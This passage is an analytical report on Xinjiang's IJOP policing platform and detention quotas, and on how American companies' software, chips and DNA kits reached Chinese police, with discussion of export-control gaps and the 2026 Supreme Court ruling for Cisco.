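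Sidik and five other former officers and administrators told AP that Xinjiang officials also set quotas for arrests. Attendance at the compulsory weekly flag-raising ceremony in Sidik's compound fell from 400 people to just over 100 as the police took residents away. An official interviewed in 2019 for Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) said that, to meet quotas, officials began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbors, and accusing them of extremism. Officials could find such people without the IJOP, so the software can't account for all the detentions.

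The same official said that officials followed the software much less closely than Abliz described. There were too many checks to do properly, the official said, so they asked leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and closed the case if the answer was yes. The two accounts may concern different things. This official was talking about routine checks and said the leading questions came later on, while Abliz was talking about lists of people to detain.

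### Errors

AP found two kinds of technical error. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people categorized as high-risk could go free. Kang does not explain whether the bug had given them the wrong rating or blocked a correct change to it. Either way, the police seem to have been unwilling or unable to release them until engineers fixed the software, which suggests that its ratings mattered a great deal.

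A former police officer in Xinjiang told AP that surveillance cameras also often misidentified people. He discovered the errors when he checked people's identity cards. This is one officer's experience, and AP gives no error rate.

Perhaps more often, accurate data led to absurd conclusions. The leaked list from Aksu includes a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Officials had recorded the length of each call to the second. When researchers called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. The program had worked as its designers intended, so better software would not have helped Ms. T.

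Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people on the Aksu list. They did not accuse any of them of committing or planning violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative, and the rest had downloaded or shared banned material.

Neither the Aksu list nor the Karakax list shows what share of all detainees the IJOP picked out, because each covers a selected group. The Aksu spreadsheet is titled "List of IJOP Trainees", so its compilers apparently selected people because the platform had flagged them. The Karakax compilers chose detainees with relatives abroad. The IJOP therefore seems far more important on the Aksu list than on the Karakax one, where its flags ranked only sixth among the reasons for detention.

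### Landasoft, CETC and the IJOP

Human Rights Watch traced the IJOP to the military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), whose subsidiary Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi supplied it. Another CETC subsidiary, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company, made the phone app. Human Rights Watch (2019) established this by matching the app's digital signature to that of another Hebei Far East app on a Chinese government website. Landasoft is not among these suppliers, but AP reported that its software, a copy of i2, powered the IJOP.

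The police database reported on by The Intercept suggests how both could be right. It came from a Landasoft product, apparently one called iTap, and it exchanged data with about a dozen apps. Its documents describe the IJOP as a separate government system that sent "pushes" to the police. Perhaps CETC built the overall platform and the app, while Landasoft supplied the part that analyzed records and tagged people. Landasoft signed its police contracts in autumn 2015, before CETC announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a program to predict terrorism. The police may therefore have connected the two systems later.

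That is a guess, and AP's leaked copy of the Landasoft software might show whether it is right. Until someone publishes a description of how the systems are connected, it is safer to say that the police used Landasoft's software with the IJOP than that Landasoft built the IJOP. Sidik's account doesn't depend on the answer, because she describes what an official did with a Landasoft program.

### How much of it was artificial intelligence

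Facial recognition uses artificial intelligence, so AI clearly helped to collect the data. It is much less certain that AI also chose the people to detain. ICIJ wrote that the IJOP used artificial intelligence to select whole categories of residents for detention. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who helped to verify the China Cables, told ICIJ that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgment. But ICIJ also wrote that the platform made its lists with an "as-yet-unknown algorithm", so it is unclear whether machine learning was involved.

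Outsiders have seen only simpler methods of selection. The app worked largely with "if a, then b" rules, officials could add up a risk score on paper, and the June 2017 bulletin tells officials to weigh tags but does not mention machine learning. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. It could not rule out more advanced analysis, because it had examined only the app and the central system remained "largely a black box". In 2017 CETC and the Xinjiang police set up a laboratory that funded research on predicting people's behavior from phone and checkpoint data, so they were apparently still trying to develop such methods during the mass detentions.

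Maya Wang, the organization's senior China researcher, called predictive policing platforms "really just a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. The evidence mostly supports this. There's no sign that anyone tested whether calls from abroad or a new phone number predict terrorism, and officials with a quota to fill would have found people anyway. But the software was more than a fig leaf, because without it officials could hardly have noticed four phone calls to Ms. T or sent out 24,412 names in a week. Wang's statement in the same publication that technology was "turbocharging" the repression seems closer to the truth.

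### The Xinjiang government's reply

The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance technologies to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects citizens' privacy and legal rights, and does not target any particular ethnicity. It said, "There is absolutely no such thing as 'large-scale human rights violations.'" It added that Western countries also use such technology, and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

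The claim about ethnicity has some support. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behavior the police app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and that the system seemed to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. But on the form from Ürümqi, people lost 10 points for being Uyghur. The police database The Intercept reported on also has a search marker that groups Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts, and no marker for Han Chinese.

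## How American technology reached Xinjiang's police

Kang reported that during the crackdown, Xinjiang's police and data systems used products from nine American companies: Oracle, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia, VMware, Esri, Seagate, Western Digital and Thermo Fisher. The clearest trail from an American company to the detentions begins with the i2 software from IBM, which isn't one of the nine.

### From i2 to Landasoft

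IBM bought i2 in 2011 and then licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell i2 to the Chinese police. Kang traces IBM's partnership with Landasoft and its affiliates to the 2000s. According to the leaked emails, IBM's agents in China sold i2 during the 2010s to the Xinjiang police, other police forces and the Ministry of State Security (China's secret police).

Landasoft then made its own platform, which a project manager there described in an email as "developed based on i2." Landasoft staff said they had copied i2 and customized it for the Chinese market, and the platform used a data visualization system that i2 had developed. Nureli Abliz saw this software at the exposition in April 2015, a few months before Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police.

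IBM told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It said it has no record of any i2 sale to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, the regional police authority, and was not aware of any dealings between Landasoft and the bureau.

IBM's answers and the emails could both be accurate. When a reseller handles a sale, the manufacturer may have no record of the final customer. An invoice or a license in the bureau's name would settle the matter, but AP cites only emails and marketing posts in its articles. AP also doesn't say whether any of the i2 sales in Xinjiang came after IBM's ban.

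The dates partly support IBM. Landasoft signed its police contracts after the partnership had ended, and there is no evidence that IBM helped sell the new platform. But Landasoft had sold i2 to the same police for years, and presumably learned from those sales what they wanted. IBM's ban also covered only two regions. In 2018 IBM held a conference in Beijing to promote i2, and an IBM marketing presentation, apparently from the same year, listed the internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou as users.

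It is less clear what Landasoft copied. The company may have taken i2's code, built on parts it had licensed, or imitated what i2 could do. If it took the code without permission, IBM was itself a victim. i2 maps links. Landasoft's program also tagged people and produced lists of names, and the emails AP quotes do not show that those functions came from i2.

### IBM and the Golden Shield

IBM had worked on Chinese police systems before it owned i2. The Chinese government began planning the Golden Shield, its national program to digitize policing, soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. According to the leaked blueprints, IBM worked with the military contractor Huadi on the program's second phase in 2009. The two also worked on the national fingerprint database and on intelligence systems for the secret police and the military. Huadi wrote "Consolidate Communist Party rule" in one blueprint.

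IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had not contemplated misuse of the systems. It also said it never sold "fingerprinting-specific" products to the Chinese government. It suspended business with Huadi in 2019.

The blueprint is limited evidence of what IBM intended, since IBM's staff may not have written or even read that line. IBM's own pamphlet is stronger evidence. In August 2009, a month after the riots in Ürümqi, IBM used it to pitch to Chinese officials, citing the riots and saying its technology could help "ensure urban safety and stability". IBM evidently knew that its customers wanted to prevent unrest, but the pamphlet does not show that anyone in Xinjiang bought anything because of it.

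### Databases, cloud software and maps

Xinjiang's police already relied on products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft by 2009, according to the three former government engineers and government contracts. AP's summary in The Denver Gazette cites procurement records and a leaked database as evidence of later use of Oracle and Microsoft software. Kalbinur Sidik remembered seeing the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel on screens at her district office. A neighborhood official told her, "We've spent a lot of money to import foreign technology." Her memory of the logos adds little to the procurement records because those logos are common on office computers.

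Oracle did not comment on the record. Microsoft said it found no sign of having "knowingly sold" anything to the police or military for Golden Shield upgrades. This statement does not rule out sales to the Xinjiang police outside that program, or sales through others that Microsoft did not know about.

AP found that Dell and VMware sold cloud software and storage devices to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organizations that gave the police data, as late as 2022. By then the detentions had been international news for years. VMware, a cloud software company that Dell acquired in 2016, advertised its cooperation with the Xinjiang authorities on its website. Dell hosted an industry summit in Ürümqi in 2019. It told AP that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with US export controls. Broadcom, which bought VMware in 2023, did not comment on the record.

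During the crackdown, Landasoft also bought software from Pivotal, an American cloud company, and in 2018 it opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, hoping to sell cloud services to the police. Amazon said that Landasoft used very little of its service, only briefly, and not for the software used in the crackdown. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal. The cloud accounts are weak evidence against Amazon and Microsoft, since either company could have provided them without knowing what Landasoft did.

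According to the blueprints, IBM, Oracle and the Californian mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for a national police mapping system in 2009. Such systems alert officers when blacklisted Uyghurs, Tibetans or dissidents leave a province, or even a village. Esri denied involvement but did not respond to the examples AP gave it.

### Chips and AI cameras

Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add artificial intelligence to camera systems. Customers across China, including in Xinjiang and Tibet, used the systems for video surveillance. The partnerships lasted until the United States imposed sanctions.

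A cloud computing center in Ürümqi also used American chips, made by Nvidia and Intel, to analyze surveillance data for the police, according to a 2020 New York Times investigation cited in *Jensen Huang’s Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (Kashgar Times, 2026). Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, had built the center. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Sugon to its Entity List of foreign organizations that face export restrictions.

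Nvidia told AP that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China, but it did not address the past. In a post from 2013 or later, it wrote that a Chinese police institute used its chips for research on surveillance. In 2022 it posted that two Chinese surveillance companies were using its chips for patrol drones and for systems that identify people by how they walk. Nvidia said those relationships had ended.

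In 2019, Intel advertised a partnership with Hisign to improve the Chinese company's fingerprint readers. Hisign sold fingerprint technology to the Xinjiang police. Intel said it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" if it learned of credible misuse.

Besides selling standard parts on the open market, Nvidia and Intel helped surveillance companies adapt their products, so they knew the general purpose. They may not have known which police force would end up with a particular camera, because a chip passes through several companies before it reaches a police officer, and its manufacturer can't track every chip.

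### A police laptop and DNA kits

In 2019 Dell announced on WeChat that it had teamed up with Yitu, a Chinese surveillance company, to sell a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition" to the Chinese police. The phrase "all-race recognition" could mean that the laptop recognized faces of every race or that it sorted people by race. AP does not report that police in Xinjiang bought one, so the announcement is evidence only of how Dell marketed to the police.

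Thermo Fisher, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, sold DNA kits to the Chinese police. Until AP contacted it in August 2025, the company stated on its website that it had designed the kits for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The site also featured a Chinese police researcher who had spoken at a 2016 conference about using the kits to identify Uyghurs and Manchus.

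Thermo Fisher replied that the kits work across diverse populations but cannot distinguish among specific ethnic groups. This may be true of the kits alone, but a researcher could still use their results to infer someone's ancestry. The company stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but it still promotes the kits to police elsewhere in China.

### Degrees of responsibility

These cases differ a good deal in how much the American company did:

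| Involvement | Example | Connection to Xinjiang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint design | IBM's work with Huadi, 2009 | Indirect, through national systems |
| Sale | Dell and VMware storage and cloud software, as late as 2022 | Customers in Xinjiang and Tibet included police or their data suppliers |
| Sale through resellers | i2 | Leaked emails show sales to Xinjiang police; IBM has no record of any |
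| Copying | Landasoft's platform | Police used it during the mass detentions |
| Marketing | IBM's pamphlet, 2009 | Cited the Ürümqi riots; no known sale |

Joint design implies the most responsibility, because a designer helps decide what a system can do. But IBM worked with Huadi years before the mass detentions, on systems for the whole country. Dell's and VMware's sales came later, when the abuses were well known, and were more closely connected to Xinjiang. A company that uses a reseller still chooses the reseller and can ask who the customers are. It has much less control over a former partner that copies its product, so IBM is hardest to blame for the software most closely connected to the detentions.

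AP does not always say whether a company sold its technology itself or a Chinese distributor did.

### Did American companies design and build the system?

Kang's broadest claim is that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who has researched how the Chinese police use American technology, went further, telling AP that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability was close to zero.

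For Xinjiang, the claim that American companies "built" the surveillance system is easier to defend than the claim that they "designed" it. American software ran the databases and American chips processed the data. But AP doesn't say how much of Xinjiang's spending or equipment was American, and much of the system was Chinese. A state-owned military contractor supplied the IJOP, and officials collected a great deal of the data door to door.

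The evidence for "designed" comes mostly from the Huadi blueprints, which concern national systems. In Xinjiang, according to the engineers, officials demanded a central database after the riots. AP cites no document showing that an American company planned the IJOP. A former Xinjiang police official whom AP calls Wang said that "these concepts all came from the West", but police can borrow a concept without an American company planning their system.

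Engineers told AP that the authorities favored Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable because it performed better and worked with the American-built systems they already had. The second reason is about the cost of switching. Landasoft, a Chinese company, was able to replace at least one American product with its own platform, but it needed the original to copy and kept buying American software.

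Sales of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions. The slowdown suggests that the police now depend on it less. Kang writes that Chinese companies have built on American technology and partly replaced it, though contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common. The slowdown doesn't show whether the police could have managed without American technology in 2017, because it came after the largest wave of detentions had ended.

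Procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong support the same conclusion. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research organization C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that police there buy surveillance equipment largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three biggest telecommunications companies. Chinese manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, remain major suppliers. Kondi agrees that China built its surveillance capacity with Western technology and partnerships, and says foreign companies remain in the supply chain. Procurement records may understate these companies' role, since a contract for a Chinese camera need not mention a foreign chip inside it.

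American companies supplied much of what the Xinjiang police needed to store and analyze data when the crackdown began. The published evidence does not show that they designed the region's system.

### Lawful sales and gaps in the law

IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon Web Services told AP that they comply with US export controls, the rules that limit which goods and software companies may sell abroad, to whom and for what use.

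That may well be true, because the rules left a lot out. The United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use. Washington did not restrict exports of mapping software until 2020, and then only narrowly. Further restrictions followed in October 2022, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*, long after the police in Xinjiang had the technology they needed.

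Four practicing lawyers told AP that sales like these could go against at least the spirit of the export laws of the time. The companies denied it. Raj Bhala, an expert in international trade law at the University of Kansas, was more cautious and called the issues "the kind of gray area that we put in exams". He saw possible violations but stressed the word "possible", said he would need more facts, and was not speaking about any particular company. To judge a sale, a lawyer would need to know the exact product, the buyer, the date and what the seller knew, and AP rarely gives all four.

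The companies' defense is stronger for general-purpose goods. A database works the same way for a hospital as for a police force, and Oracle or Microsoft could hardly foresee every use. The defense is much weaker when a company itself advertises a police use. In 2022 the hard drive manufacturer Seagate said on WeChat that it sold drives "tailor made" for AI video systems, which police could use to "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on police blacklists.

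### Washington's part and the Cisco ruling

*US government allowed and even helped US firms sell tech* (AP News, October 2025) reported that five Republican and Democratic administrations had repeatedly allowed American companies to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies, and had sometimes actively helped with the sales. The Commerce Department administers export controls, but its trade promotion service also helped match American companies with Chinese police and security buyers for more than a decade, according to Biometric Update.

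China was getting around the US ban on exports of powerful AI chips by renting them through American cloud services. Lawmakers in Congress tried four times to close this loophole between September 2024 and September 2025. The Associated Press found that all four attempts failed after more than 100 lobbyists from technology companies and trade associations tried to influence the proposals.

Victims have also lost one way to take suppliers to court. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had knowingly developed technology that enabled the Chinese government to surveil and persecute them. Cisco disputed this and warned of a flood of lawsuits over "legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". A federal appeals court let the case proceed, but in February 2026 the US government asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, according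 to Law360.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that covers violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that neither law now allows private lawsuits for aiding and abetting human rights abuses. The same limit would apply to a Uyghur suing an American supplier on that basis.

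The ruling does not establish that Cisco was innocent, and it does not change export controls. The majority wrote that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* treats this as speculation. That skepticism seems fair, given the four failed attempts in Congress.

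### Nvidia before Congress

In December 2026, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mainly about chip smuggling and suspected Chinese espionage. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

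Two days earlier, members of two House committees had interviewed Jensen Huang under oath. One question concerned the companies' main defense. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he would still sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale was legal. This is the committee's paraphrase, and the two chairmen sharply criticize him. They called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.
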